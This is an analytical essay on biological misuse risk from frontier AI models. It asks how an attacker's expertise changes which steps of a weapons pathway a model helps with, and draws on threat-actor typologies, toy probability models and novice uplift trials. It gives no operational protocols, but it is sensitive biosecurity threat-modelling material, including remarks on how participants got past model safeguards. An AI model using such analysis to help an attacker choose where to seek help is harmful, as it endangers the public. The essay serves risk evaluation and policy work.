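# How attacker expertise changes which misuse steps require a frontier model

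## Attackers, steps and what it means to need a frontier model

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. The companies that build them test whether a model could help someone carry out a serious attack, especially one using a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The answer depends heavily on who the attacker is.

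Suppose a novice who has never worked in a laboratory and a biologist with a doctorate and ten years at the bench each want to recreate a known dangerous virus. The novice will struggle to tell good instructions from bad ones, and will probably fail at the practical work even with good ones. The biologist finds much of that work familiar, but has never had to buy equipment without an employer's name on the order, or hide a project from colleagues and the police. Because they get stuck at different steps, the same model could matter to both for different reasons, or matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other.

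Developers protect their models with safeguards that include refusals, automatic filters that catch dangerous requests, account monitoring and identity checks. If novices need help at most steps and specialists at only one or two, a safeguard that stops novices may do little to stop specialists, who ask for less and can give better reasons for asking.

### Pathways, baselines and need

A pathway is the ordered series of steps from intention to harm, all of which must succeed. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, set out a pathway for chemical and biological attacks as part of a study for Amazon. Its steps are choosing a weapon and target, acquiring resources, production, weaponisation, deployment, and finally protecting oneself and getting past defences. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities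 and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the non-profit GovAI, groups the difficulties of an attack with a contagious virus into finding a pathogen that would cause an epidemic, doing the laboratory work, and running the operation undetected. Many of the experts Righetti interviewed stressed that no single one of these blocks every attempt, and that removing one would not make attempts certain to succeed.

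Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance that the model causes. It is measured against a baseline, which is what the same person could do without the frontier model, using the internet, books, colleagues and older or freely downloadable models. Researchers have not settled on one definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a paper from the research organisation RAND, which counts any rise in human performance from access to AI, with the UK AI Safety Institute's usage, which concerns how bad actors might use AI for harmful tasks in the real world. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the phrase "real uplift" for cases where AI makes an untrained person competent at a practical skill. On that definition, a virologist can hardly receive uplift at the bench, because she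 is already competent. RAND's broad definition is better suited to comparing novices with specialists, because both can gain under it.

The choice of baseline can change a result as much as the choice of model. Gupta and colleagues compared model users with people who had only a search engine. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which AI systems without safeguards helped substantially more than internet access alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a harder comparison, a small trial by Beam's developer of whether Beam gives a novice more help with planning than Kimi K3, a model anyone can download. A model could easily show large uplift over a search engine and none over Kimi K3, and both results would be correct. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk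 Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, writes that evaluators with different assumptions about the attacker are each "measuring a delta against a different zero".

Baselines also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The US biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed around 4,500 people, according to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo got through many of the steps with fewer than two dozen technical members, though it ultimately failed. In 2017 two Canadian scientists rebuilt an extinct animal virus for about $100,000. Some of what an attacker can do today comes from cheaper biotechnology and should not be credited to a language model.

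A step needs a frontier model, for a given attacker, if that attacker would probably fail it at the baseline and probably complete it with the model's help. That is, the chance of completing the step is below one half at the baseline (*p*) and above one half with the model (*q*). A biologist who would finish the step anyway, but finishes it in half the time with the model, does not need the model. A novice who fails with or without the model does not need it for that step either, because what they lack is hands-on skill. The number of steps that need a model therefore does not simply rise as expertise falls.

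Righetti estimates that only about a third of the people who put a month into such a project would still be working on it after three. Even a model that only speeds up a step can therefore make success likely for someone who would otherwise have given up.

Uplift at a single step is also a poor guide to uplift over the whole pathway. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes large uplift in information, substantial uplift in design-related tasks, and low and uncertain uplift across the full operational chain.

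### The range of attackers

Righetti sets out five types of attacker, with rough budgets and qualifications for each.

| Attacker | People | Facilities | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert individuals | 1–5, none with more than an undergraduate degree | Basic set-up at home | $10,000–$1 million |
| Highly skilled individuals | 1–5, with PhDs in a relevant field | Possible access to a university facility | $10,000–$1 million |
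| Somewhat capable group | Up to tens of relevant PhDs | Moderately sophisticated | $1 million–$100 million |
| Moderately capable group | More than tens of relevant PhDs, plausibly with state ties | Purpose-built | $10 million–$1 billion |
| Highly capable group | A world-class team from industry and academia, probably with state ties | State of the art | Over $100 million, up to $10 billion |

The first two rows have the same headcount and budget but differ in training and the laboratory access that tends to come with it, so they are the natural pair to compare to see what expertise changes. The lower rows have historical counterparts. Aum Shinrikyo spent an estimated $60 million on weapons of mass destruction, according to Righetti's inflation-adjusted figure, and the Soviet biological programme cost about $35 billion, more than the largest budget in the table.

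Righetti cites a 2024 assessment by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which drew on 12 experts. It gave novices a 0–5% chance of success, highly skilled individuals 55–75%, and somewhat capable groups 40–50%. Skilled individuals scored higher than groups with far more money, which suggests either that the rows don't follow a simple order of capability or that the judgements of 12 people are noisy. The gap between novices and highly skilled individuals is wide enough that it would remain even if the estimates were quite noisy.

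The first row also combines people whom other studies separate. It includes both people with no scientific training and technical generalists, who have a science or engineering degree but no practice in the relevant speciality. For the biological part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required "non-experts" to have completed at least one college course in microbiology or a related life science, but not a degree in biology. A result about "novices" in one study may therefore concern people whom another study would have excluded.

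### What expertise consists of

Righetti sorts attackers by education because the literature and data are organised that way, and notes that one could sort them by wealth or "agenticness" instead. Education is a proxy for several abilities that often don't go together: subject knowledge, laboratory skill, the ability to plan and conceal an operation, and skill at using AI.

Subject knowledge is narrower than a degree title suggests. Some of Righetti's interviewees thought that even a biologist with a laboratory PhD would struggle to reproduce a known pathogen outside her own speciality, while others thought that most novices could manage with online courses. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a doctorate in neuroscience describes looking up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein structures,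 and getting lost in the results. A chatbot could explain the terms, but turning the explanations into something usable would still have been exhausting. The scholar Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose typology Zhang adopts, is stricter and reserves "expert" for people who combine advanced theory with practical experience of weapons work. She calls people who have the theory and the discipline but not that experience "sub-experts", a group that would include almost every virologist in the world.

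Skill at the bench is largely what the literature calls tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and seldom write down. Whether a model can supply it is one of the main points in dispute. Zhang follows the sociologist Harry Collins in separating a weak form from a somatic form, which lives in the body, and a communal one. Text can plausibly convey the weak form, which goes unwritten only out of habit or convenience, but it is much harder to see how text alone could train somebody's hands. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, suggested to Transformer that people may call some knowledge tacit only because they need years of experience to hold so many scattered facts in mind, a limit that language models do not share. If Götting is right, a model can supply more bench skill than biologists have assumed, though still not the manual part.

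Planning and concealment require different skills from laboratory work. Righetti models success in the laboratory separately from success in the operation, which covers obtaining materials, setting up a working laboratory, avoiding detection and releasing the result. Many interviewees thought the operational hurdles were significantly lower than the scientific ones, but they also pointed out that lone attackers are often incompetent and leak their plans. Aum Shinrikyo's members made a nerve agent but released it badly on the Tokyo subway, a failure of planning more than of chemistry. However, reviewers of Righetti's draft observed that anyone capable and stubborn enough to succeed in the laboratory is more likely than average to succeed in the operation too.

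Skill at using AI is the newest attribute, and Zhang keeps it separate from prior knowledge of the subject. Zhang grades it from typing requests into an existing chatbot, through running models on one's own machines and building automated workflows around them, to retraining a model. Zhang also lists organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A label such as "low-skilled actor" hides how much an attacker can vary across these attributes. A small extremist cell, for example, might have little money and no facilities but know its subject well and have months to spare.

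### Two test cases

The virologist who has never bought equipment covertly has a high baseline at the laboratory steps, so by the definition above she needs no frontier model there, however much time one might save her. She is a novice at acquisition and concealment, but she may not need a model for those steps either. If Righetti's interviewees are right that these hurdles are the lower ones, a careful and persistent person may get over them unaided. She may also have a route through her own institution that no outsider has. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) treats insiders as a distinct risk because they can bypass verification and monitoring. So she could need a frontier model for one or two steps, or for none. OpenAI's February 2025 assessment of its Deep Research tool, which CSIS quotes, fits a count of one or two. OpenAI found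 that the tool could help experts with operational planning for a known biological threat, at a time when it judged its models only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. However, this finding does not show that the experts needed the tool, since they might have succeeded without it.

The second case is a person who knows no biology but is very good with AI models. This person gets more out of a frontier model than an ordinary novice would, by breaking problems into parts, checking answers against one another and noticing when an answer is made up. This skill raises *q*, but it also raises *p*, because the baseline includes models that anyone can download, and this person can run them properly. At steps that consist mostly of finding and organising information, the skilled user may therefore need a *frontier* model less than a clumsy user does. The skilled user's uplift would look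 large in a trial with an internet-only baseline, but might be very small in a trial like Beam's. The advantage shrinks at the bench, because being good with models does not give someone manual skill, and a person who knows no biology has few ways to tell whether an experiment has worked.

### Three claims that people run together

People arguing about novices and experts often conflate three questions: who gains most from a model, who becomes dangerous first as models improve, and who adds most to total risk. The answers can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical model might raise a novice's chance of completing the whole pathway from 0.1% to 1%, and a specialist's from 20% to 30%.

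Whether the novice or the specialist gained more depends on the measure. Relative uplift is assisted success divided by baseline success. The novice's chance of success rose tenfold, while the specialist's rose by a factor of only 1.5. Absolute uplift is the difference between the two chances, which was 10 percentage points for the specialist and 0.9 for the novice. Chan and colleagues make a similar point that states and equally well-resourced groups may receive less relative uplift because their baseline is already high, but even a modest improvement could matter more for them.

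It is easier to say who becomes dangerous first in this example. The specialist reaches the threshold sooner whatever success rate we treat as dangerous, and if that rate is 20%, may have reached it before the model existed.

Total risk also depends on how many people of each sort there are and how many of them want to do harm. If there are a hundred ill-intentioned novices for every ill-intentioned specialist, specialists account for two thirds of the expected successes before the model is available. The model then adds nine times as many successes among novices as among specialists. If the ratio is ten to one instead, it adds about the same number in each group. Righetti's far more careful estimates follow the same general pattern as the hundred-to-one case: experts make up a significant part of today's risk, but AI has the most room to change that risk through non-experts.

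Some public disagreements look smaller once it is clear that the two sides are making different claims. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices, because they thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person with AI. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has warned in an essay that there may be many malicious but otherwise average people who would have a powerful model's intelligence to draw on. The experts were comparing individuals' chances of success, while Amodei's concern in that passage was how many such people there may be.

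## How expertise changes the number of steps that need help

One way to compare a novice with a specialist is to give each of them a chance of success at every step and multiply the chances together. Walsh (2024), in *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, does this for a biological attack in five steps, from having the idea to delivering the weapon. For a pathway of *n* steps,

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

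where *P* is the chance of completing the whole pathway and each *p* is the chance of completing one step once the earlier ones have succeeded. Each *p* depends on the attacker's skills, knowledge and resources, and on outside obstacles such as export controls. A low chance at any one step drags down the whole product, however good the others are.

### An invented example

Suppose a pathway has eight steps (all the numbers here are invented). The novice's chance of success is about 0.5 at every step. The specialist's is 0.95 at six familiar steps and 0.3 at two unfamiliar ones. Wherever the model helps, it raises either person's chance to 0.8.

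| Attacker | Steps at which the model helps | Calculation | Chance of completing the pathway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | None | 0.5⁸ | 0.4% |
| Novice | Two | 0.8² × 0.5⁶ | 1% |
| Novice | Six | 0.8⁶ × 0.5² | 7% |
| Novice | All eight | 0.8⁸ | 17% |
| Specialist | None | 0.95⁶ × 0.3² | 7% |
| Specialist | The two unfamiliar ones | 0.95⁶ × 0.8² | 47% |

The novice starts with a 0.4% overall chance of success, and each improved step multiplies that chance by 1.6, so the novice needs help at six of the eight steps to match an unaided specialist's 7%. Help at two steps raises the specialist's chance from 7% to 47%. Making her perfect at the other six steps instead would raise it only to 9%. This is why it seems natural to say that novices need a frontier model at many steps and specialists at one or two.

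The example generously assumes that the novice has a 0.5 chance of success even at the two steps that the specialist finds hard. If the novice's chance at those steps is 0.3, the same as the specialist's, the novice's unaided chance of completing every step falls to 0.14%. Help at those two steps then multiplies either person's chance of overall success by about seven, but it raises the specialist's to 47% and the novice's only to 1%. Righetti's interviewees made a similar point when they described a "swiss cheese" defence, in which every layer has holes, and removing one layer matters less when the remaining layers are strong. For the novice, the other steps are those strong remaining layers.

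Small gains at each step can combine into a large gain overall. Walsh used scores from a 2024 OpenAI trial in which 100 people wrote answers to five planning tasks. All of them had the internet, and half also had a chatbot. Walsh treated the 0-to-10 accuracy scores as chances of success, sampled from them 10,000 times and multiplied the results across the five tasks. The average chance of completing all five steps was 0.5% without the chatbot and 1.7% with it. A rise of just over a quarter at each step is enough to produce this threefold difference. However, OpenAI had found no statistically significant difference between the groups, and multiplying five noisy scores magnifies the noise as well as any real gain. Walsh also points out that writing a good plan is different from carrying it out.

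A real novice's chance of success would also vary from step to step. Walsh roughly rates an unskilled attacker's chance as high for coming up with the idea, medium for delivery, and low for acquisition, production and weaponisation. Walsh also rates production and weaponisation as needing a great deal of knowledge, but acquisition as needing little. Acquisition is presumably hard because of the controls on it, so a model that only teaches science would not help much there.

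### How finely to divide the pathway

The number of steps that need a model depends on how a study divides the work. Righetti cites a laboratory procedure for one virus that has 14 hard steps, all of which another study would group under "production". He estimates that about 20% of biologists with a laboratory PhD would succeed at the laboratory work, against about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If each person's chance of success were the same at all 14 steps, those totals would correspond to about 89% per step for the PhD biologists and 72% for the people with bachelor's degrees.

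On those figures, the graduate would probably pass each of the 14 steps taken singly, and so would need a frontier model at none of them, but would still fail 99 times in 100 overall. If the 14 steps are counted as one, the graduate may need a model for that step. The specialist in the invented example can also go from needing a model at some steps to needing it at none. If each step she has a 0.3 chance of passing is split into two steps at 0.55, she is more likely than not to pass any single step on the list. A count of "one or two steps" is therefore meaningful only when the steps are large and the novice and the specialist face the same list. The overall chances of success are safer to compare because they don't depend on how the pathway is divided.

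### Specialists with more than two gaps

One person is unlikely to have expertise in six steps out of eight. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that each stage of a weapons programme calls for different expertise and that no individual holds all the unwritten knowledge involved. Her main example is a Soviet weapon that one institute designed and another facility had to produce. The second facility had professional staff, samples and extensive instructions, yet it took five years to succeed. Scientists from the original institute had to work alongside the staff to fill gaps in their knowledge, and adapting the instructions to the new site took three further years of experiments.

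This is good evidence that trained people can fail at a neighbouring step even with written instructions. It is weaker evidence of how many such steps a small attack would involve, because the Soviet facility was making a weapon at industrial scale. Aum Shinrikyo is closer to the cases that worry AI developers. In *Tacit Knowledge*, part of a series on the blog Second Thoughts, Olvera notes that the cult had doctors, engineers and microbiologists and an estimated $1 billion. When its members sprayed what they believed was a deadly bacterium from a rooftop, nobody was harmed. Olvera argues that this was because the experts had no experience with the particular steps the attack required.

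Suppose the specialist is skilled at only four steps and has a 0.3 chance of success at each of the other four. Her chance of succeeding unaided is 0.7%, not far above the novice's. Help at two of the hard steps raises it to 5%, and she needs help at all four to reach 33%. She is better described as a novice with some useful skills. Colleagues with other specialities could fill the gaps without any AI, but someone who works alone to avoid discovery can't use their help, and a model might replace part of what they would have contributed. The "one or two steps" description fits a small mixed team, or an unusually broad individual, better than it fits a typical scientist acting alone.

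A specialist also faces more hard steps when attempting a threat that nobody has made before. Righetti rates choosing a pathogen that would reliably cause an epidemic as a hard step, and says that even experts would struggle to find a new one. In the next essay in her series, *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera borrows a comparison with rocketry from the microbiologist Michael Montague. When a rocket fails, the engineers usually learn which part broke and can tell that they are getting closer. A biologist designing something new may work for years without learning whether the goal is close, distant or impossible.

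If novelty adds two steps, each with a 0.1 chance of success, the broad specialist's overall chance falls from 7% to 0.07% without the model and from 47% to 0.5% with it. She needs a model at the new steps only if it can help her there. Olvera doubts that it can, because few people have done such work, little of it is published, and the missing data have to come from experiments. In Olvera's view, the specialist would fail at these steps with or without a model.

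### Steps that depend on one another

Multiplication gives the right answer for one person whose chance of success at each step is known, but it can be badly wrong when applied to a group's averages. Suppose half of all novices have a chance of 0.9 at every step and the other half have 0.1. The average chance at each step is 0.5, as before, and multiplying the averages gives a 0.4% chance of completing all eight steps, but 22% of the group would complete them. Nearly all the successes come from the capable half, who need no help at any step, while the other half need help at every step. The "novice" who needs help at most steps may therefore be an average of two groups, neither of which closely fits that description.

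Righetti's estimate has a milder form of the problem. He borrows a 3% error rate from surgery for each of the 14 laboratory steps, which gives a 65% chance of success, but he warns that this is too low. A surgeon who has succeeded ten times is probably better than average, and so more likely than average to succeed the eleventh time. This correction would disappear if success were mostly luck, but that seems unlikely in a laboratory, so multiplying a group's average scores at separate steps will underestimate its most skilled members' chance of success.

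Mistakes also carry over from one step to the next. According to Olvera, a novice can follow the same written instructions as an experienced scientist, ruin the sample, and not understand why for weeks, if ever. Someone who skips a check may discover the failure three steps later, though checking can itself contaminate the material.

Knowing which step failed greatly improves a novice's chances. Suppose she can try each step twice. If she can see which step went wrong and repeat only that one, her chance at each step rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and her overall chance rises from 0.4% to 10%. If she learns only at the end that something went wrong and has to start over, the second attempt raises her overall chance to just 0.8%. Some of the novice's many gaps could therefore be a single gap, the inability to diagnose a failure, recurring at many steps. A model that was good at diagnosis could help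 across the whole pathway without teaching her much about any particular step.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that novices could use such help well. She points to experiments in which AI-generated instructions and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors, and argues that people without knowledge of the field could not spot them. Experts can judge the advice better, although they still have to test it in the laboratory. If she is right, the example overstates how much the model helps novices by assuming that it raises everyone to 0.8. If a novice reaches only 0.65 with help, then help at all eight steps gives a 3% chance of success instead of 17%. This objection should weaken as models make fewer errors, but it will still apply while a novice has to describe what happened in the laboratory and may not know which details matter.

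### Skills that take weeks and skills that take years

The gap between novices and specialists varies with the laboratory skills a project needs. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, a post by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak that SecureBio published in October 2026, ranks these skills by how long they take to learn.

| Skill | What it involves | Time to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Separate hand skills with an obvious test of success | Days with supervision, weeks without |
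| Carrying out a workflow | Running a procedure in order and on time without missing anything | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Spotting known problems that have documented fixes | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure | Adjusting it to local equipment, scale or materials | Months to years |
| Diagnosing new failures | Working out what went wrong when no documentation covers it | Years |

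The scale runs from routine execution to expert judgement, which exists only in the expert's head. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but they object that people use "tacit knowledge" for everything on the scale, which makes it all look as hard as expert judgement. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational skills, which someone can learn within weeks from widely available material.

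A novice lacks all five skills. A specialist who moves to a neighbouring field probably keeps the first three, since steady hands and orderly habits carry over, but loses some of her ability to adapt procedures and diagnose new failures, because she developed it over years of working with particular materials. The novice is therefore a few months of practice behind the specialist on a project that needs only the first three skills, but years behind on one that needs the last two, where the specialist may also get stuck.

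Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are common, noting that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 and that 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition in engineering living systems. Teenagers have grown gene-edited bacteria at home. These examples show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but most of the students had teachers, working equipment and no need to hide, so the examples are weaker evidence of how quickly a person could learn alone.

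Righetti collected forecasts from 46 subject-matter experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records, and these were more pessimistic about beginners. The median respondent gave a science or engineering graduate a 0.8% chance of laboratory success after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. A year is more than enough for the first three skills in the table, so the one-year figure should be much higher if those skills were sufficient. The typical respondent must have thought that something further down the table was also necessary. However, the answers differed by several orders of magnitude, so the median is weak evidence against Jia and colleagues.

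Righetti calculates from these forecasts that 85% of expected successes among such graduates would come from those who put in at least six months, although most would have given up by then. If a model only saved time, the extra successes would come from people who would otherwise have given up.

### The case that physical steps stay hard

Olvera doubts that models can help much with the physical work. She lists the difficult steps as obtaining materials, assembling DNA, growing a live organism, stabilising it, testing it and deploying it, and says that AI helps substantially only with the first. The rest are manual and differ from organism to organism. Biological materials spoil, sometimes within limits that nobody has published. Equipment drifts and breaks, and an attacker working in secret cannot call a technician or ask a colleague for advice. She calculates that seven steps with a 50%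 chance of success each give less than a 1% chance overall, and concludes that improving a few of them barely helps an unskilled attacker. She also cites the largest laboratory trial with novices, in which AI did not meaningfully improve performance on complete workflows.

In the invented example, if the model can help with only three of the eight steps and the other five are physical, the novice ends up at 1.6%. The specialist reaches 47% if her two gaps are in planning, but stays at 7% if they are in bench techniques she has never practised. Olvera's argument about the limits of a model's help therefore applies to specialists too, although she accepts that they are much more likely to succeed within their own speciality.

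Olvera and SecureBio disagree less than they seem to about how long manual techniques take to learn. Olvera says that students sometimes need more than 50 attempts before they can measure small amounts of liquid properly, and Jia and colleagues say that manual techniques take days or weeks to learn. Both can be true, since a person can make 50 attempts in a few days. A reader with laboratory experience, commenting under Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge*, thought that basic coordination and first-year college science would be enough for most of the tasks she describes. The main disagreement between Olvera and SecureBio is whether a dangerous project can succeed on routine skills, or whether something will eventually go wrong that only an experienced person could fix.

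Brent and McKelvey (2025) agree with SecureBio in their RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They describe a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and argue that much of what makes such projects succeed can be put into words. They also report that three models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on part of the work of producing a virus. However, the Norwegian case involved chemistry, where nothing has to be kept alive. The model tests showed that the guidance was correct but didn't show that a beginner could follow it.

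On either view, a novice needs a *frontier* model at fewer steps. If Olvera is right, a model cannot give novices enough of the help they need at the physical steps. If Jia and colleagues are right, a persistent novice can learn the basic physical steps through weeks of practice with ordinary training material, and that practice counts as part of the baseline. The remaining steps are those where the novice lacks information or cannot diagnose a problem, and where practice alone would take too long. A novice has more of these steps than a specialist, but perhaps not "most steps".

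Some steps may stop depending on the attacker's skill. Walsh assumed in 2024 that AI tools were not mature enough to replace a step reliably. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software, could manage initial interactions with specialised biological tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes agents choosing a suitable tool, running it and translating its output into plain language. This evidence is early and concerns only work done on a computer. But if an agent could complete two of the eight steps with a 95% chance of success on each, anyone with access to it would have the same chance on those steps. The novice would still have to complete the other six, so their overall chance of success would be only 1.4%. It would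 be 66% for a specialist whose two hard steps were the ones the agent could complete.

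## What trials with novices have found

To measure how much AI models help novices, several research teams have recruited people with little or no laboratory training and given some of them models and the rest only the internet. On tasks done at a computer, novices with models have scored several times higher than those without. In the largest laboratory trial, which used models from mid-2025, the two groups completed the main sequence of tasks about equally often.

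### Tasks done at a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested 57 people on eight sets of biology questions and tasks. (This Zhang is not the one who wrote the taxonomy of threat actors.) Ten came from subjects such as English, film and psychology. They answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding or design task, either with models or with only the internet. People with models could use several from the first half of 2025 and compare the answers. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

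Novices with models had 4.16 times the odds of being right compared with novices who had the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about 3.4 times as high and an increase of about 12 percentage points.

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, whose questions are about what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. Each question lists several statements, and a person gets credit only for selecting all the true ones and no others. Novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

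Assisted novices beat experts on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The exception was general molecular biology, where experts scored 32.5% and assisted novices 25.3%. These comparisons favor the novices, who had up to an hour and a half per question, while experts had 15 to 30 minutes. They also exclude specialists using the same models, the group that most worries many biosecurity experts.

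A novice who scores 27.7% still gets most of the questions wrong. A step as hard as those questions would not need a frontier model in the sense defined earlier, because the novice would probably fail it with or without one. The clearest candidate for a step that did need one was a coding task on which the average score rose from 17% to 78%. But test questions are only a rough guide to the steps in a project, because test designers pick hard questions and someone carrying out a plan can sometimes get by with a partly right answer.

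Models made no clear difference on the longest task, a multi-stage virology design problem. Novices averaged 53% with models and 58% without. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the key published paper, and they suspect that this let participants read about the right method instead of having to search for it. If so, models helped novices on the other tasks partly by finding the right source, and someone who already had that source would gain less. The evidence for this is thin, since only about 15 people did the task and the researchers accidentally left a required part out of the instructions.

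Participants recorded their best guess every half hour. On most of the sets, scores kept rising as the session went on for people with models, but hardly moved for people with the internet. Participants most often said the models helped most by explaining concepts, and only 12% said by catching errors. Yet correcting major errors was one of the things that increased most when people had models. That estimate is very imprecise, but it fits the suggestion that many of a novice's gaps come from being unable to work out what has gone wrong.

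On many of the tests, a model working alone did better than a novice using models. The best model scored 49% on the molecular biology test, while assisted novices scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, a test of practical research skills, it scored 61% and they scored 42%. Assisted novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, by 28% to 21%. However, a few participants had found questions from that collection online, so this exception may not mean much.

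Novices therefore lost some accuracy between reading a model's answer and submitting their own. About 83% of those with models tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Checking helps only if the person can recognise a right answer, and Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Participants who said they were completely confident were right about 45% of the time with models and 35% without. Some participants had experience of testing models or writing prompts, so ordinary novices might lose more accuracy.

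Almost 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. Like the figures for checking, this one comes from software that labelled participants' written responses, and is only approximate. The same software recorded refusals by a model for 22% of participants in the condition without models.

According to Zhang and colleagues, novices in Anthropic's trials showed notable uplift at planning how to acquire a biological weapon when they used Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, and this contributed to Anthropic's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards. Earlier uplift studies often had only 8 to 10 participants and tested one model at a time. Results from so few people can justify caution about a release, but they give only a rough estimate of the size of the effect.

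### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Unlike these participants, novices in a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States had to carry out an experiment. The researchers wanted to measure gains in practical skill rather than knowledge, and they recruited employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Some had an AI reasoning model and others had only the internet. They had to put supplied DNA into common laboratory bacteria, get the bacteria to make a marker molecule, and use an instrument to confirm the result. The researchers also watched how participants dealt with the model, the equipment and one another. They stress that such studies are hard to run well and can take months to plan. Because the pilot was small, it is better evidence of how to run a trial than of how large the uplift is.

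*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. Righetti was one of the paper's two senior authors. The 153 participants had each spent no more than two weeks on the relevant kinds of laboratory work. About four in five were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects, so many already had some knowledge of the field. They also scored about one standard deviation above the general average on a test of nonverbal reasoning.

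Each participant worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The organisers set goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Of the 153 participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, while the other 76 could use only the internet. The models ran without their usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before being assigned to a group. The staff who judged the results did not know who was in which group.

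All five tasks used low-risk materials. Three of them, the core tasks, stood in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The success rates in the table come from Active Site's summary for general readers, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* The last row uses the more exact figures from Hong and colleagues.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
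| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring an amount of RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The last row compares five successes with four. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with the model either cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is reasonable evidence against a very large effect, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

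Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants. They estimated a 1.42-fold gain on a typical task of this kind (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 86% probability that the AI models helped at all. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is less trustworthy than a planned test, but other versions of the statistical model gave similar estimates.

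Of the individual tasks, keeping cells alive showed the strongest sign of a benefit. Model users succeeded about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts. They also had a higher success rate. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance across all 153 participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session (80% against 63%). The analysis of all participants is more reliable, because people may stop coming when the work is going badly.

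Models also helped people get started. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the liquid-measuring exercise into 22 steps and found the model group ahead at 21 of them. Active Site counts 17 steps and puts the model group ahead at 16. The single exception was the last step of assembling DNA, where the model group lost its lead. The steps are not separate pieces of evidence, because anyone who gets further into a task adds to the count at every step along the way. An analysis of the furthest step each person reached avoids this problem and gives a probability of between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, that the models helped.

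On these averages, none of the five tasks needed a mid-2025 frontier model. Most participants managed the first two tasks in the table with the internet alone, and most failed the other three with or without a model. But averages can hide an effect on participants who were close to succeeding. If the difference in keeping cells alive is real, about one participant in seven succeeded at that task because of the models.

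Success at the hard tasks was concentrated in a few people. In the internet group, 9 people produced the virus and 14 assembled the DNA. Five did both, whereas only one or two would be expected to if success at the two tasks were unrelated. This pattern makes multiplying a group's average scores misleading. Keeping cells alive was the only task on which Hong and colleagues could look for such differences. People who did well on the reasoning test succeeded at it more often, while previous laboratory experience made no clear difference within the trial's narrow range. So a few able novices completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks without any AI model.

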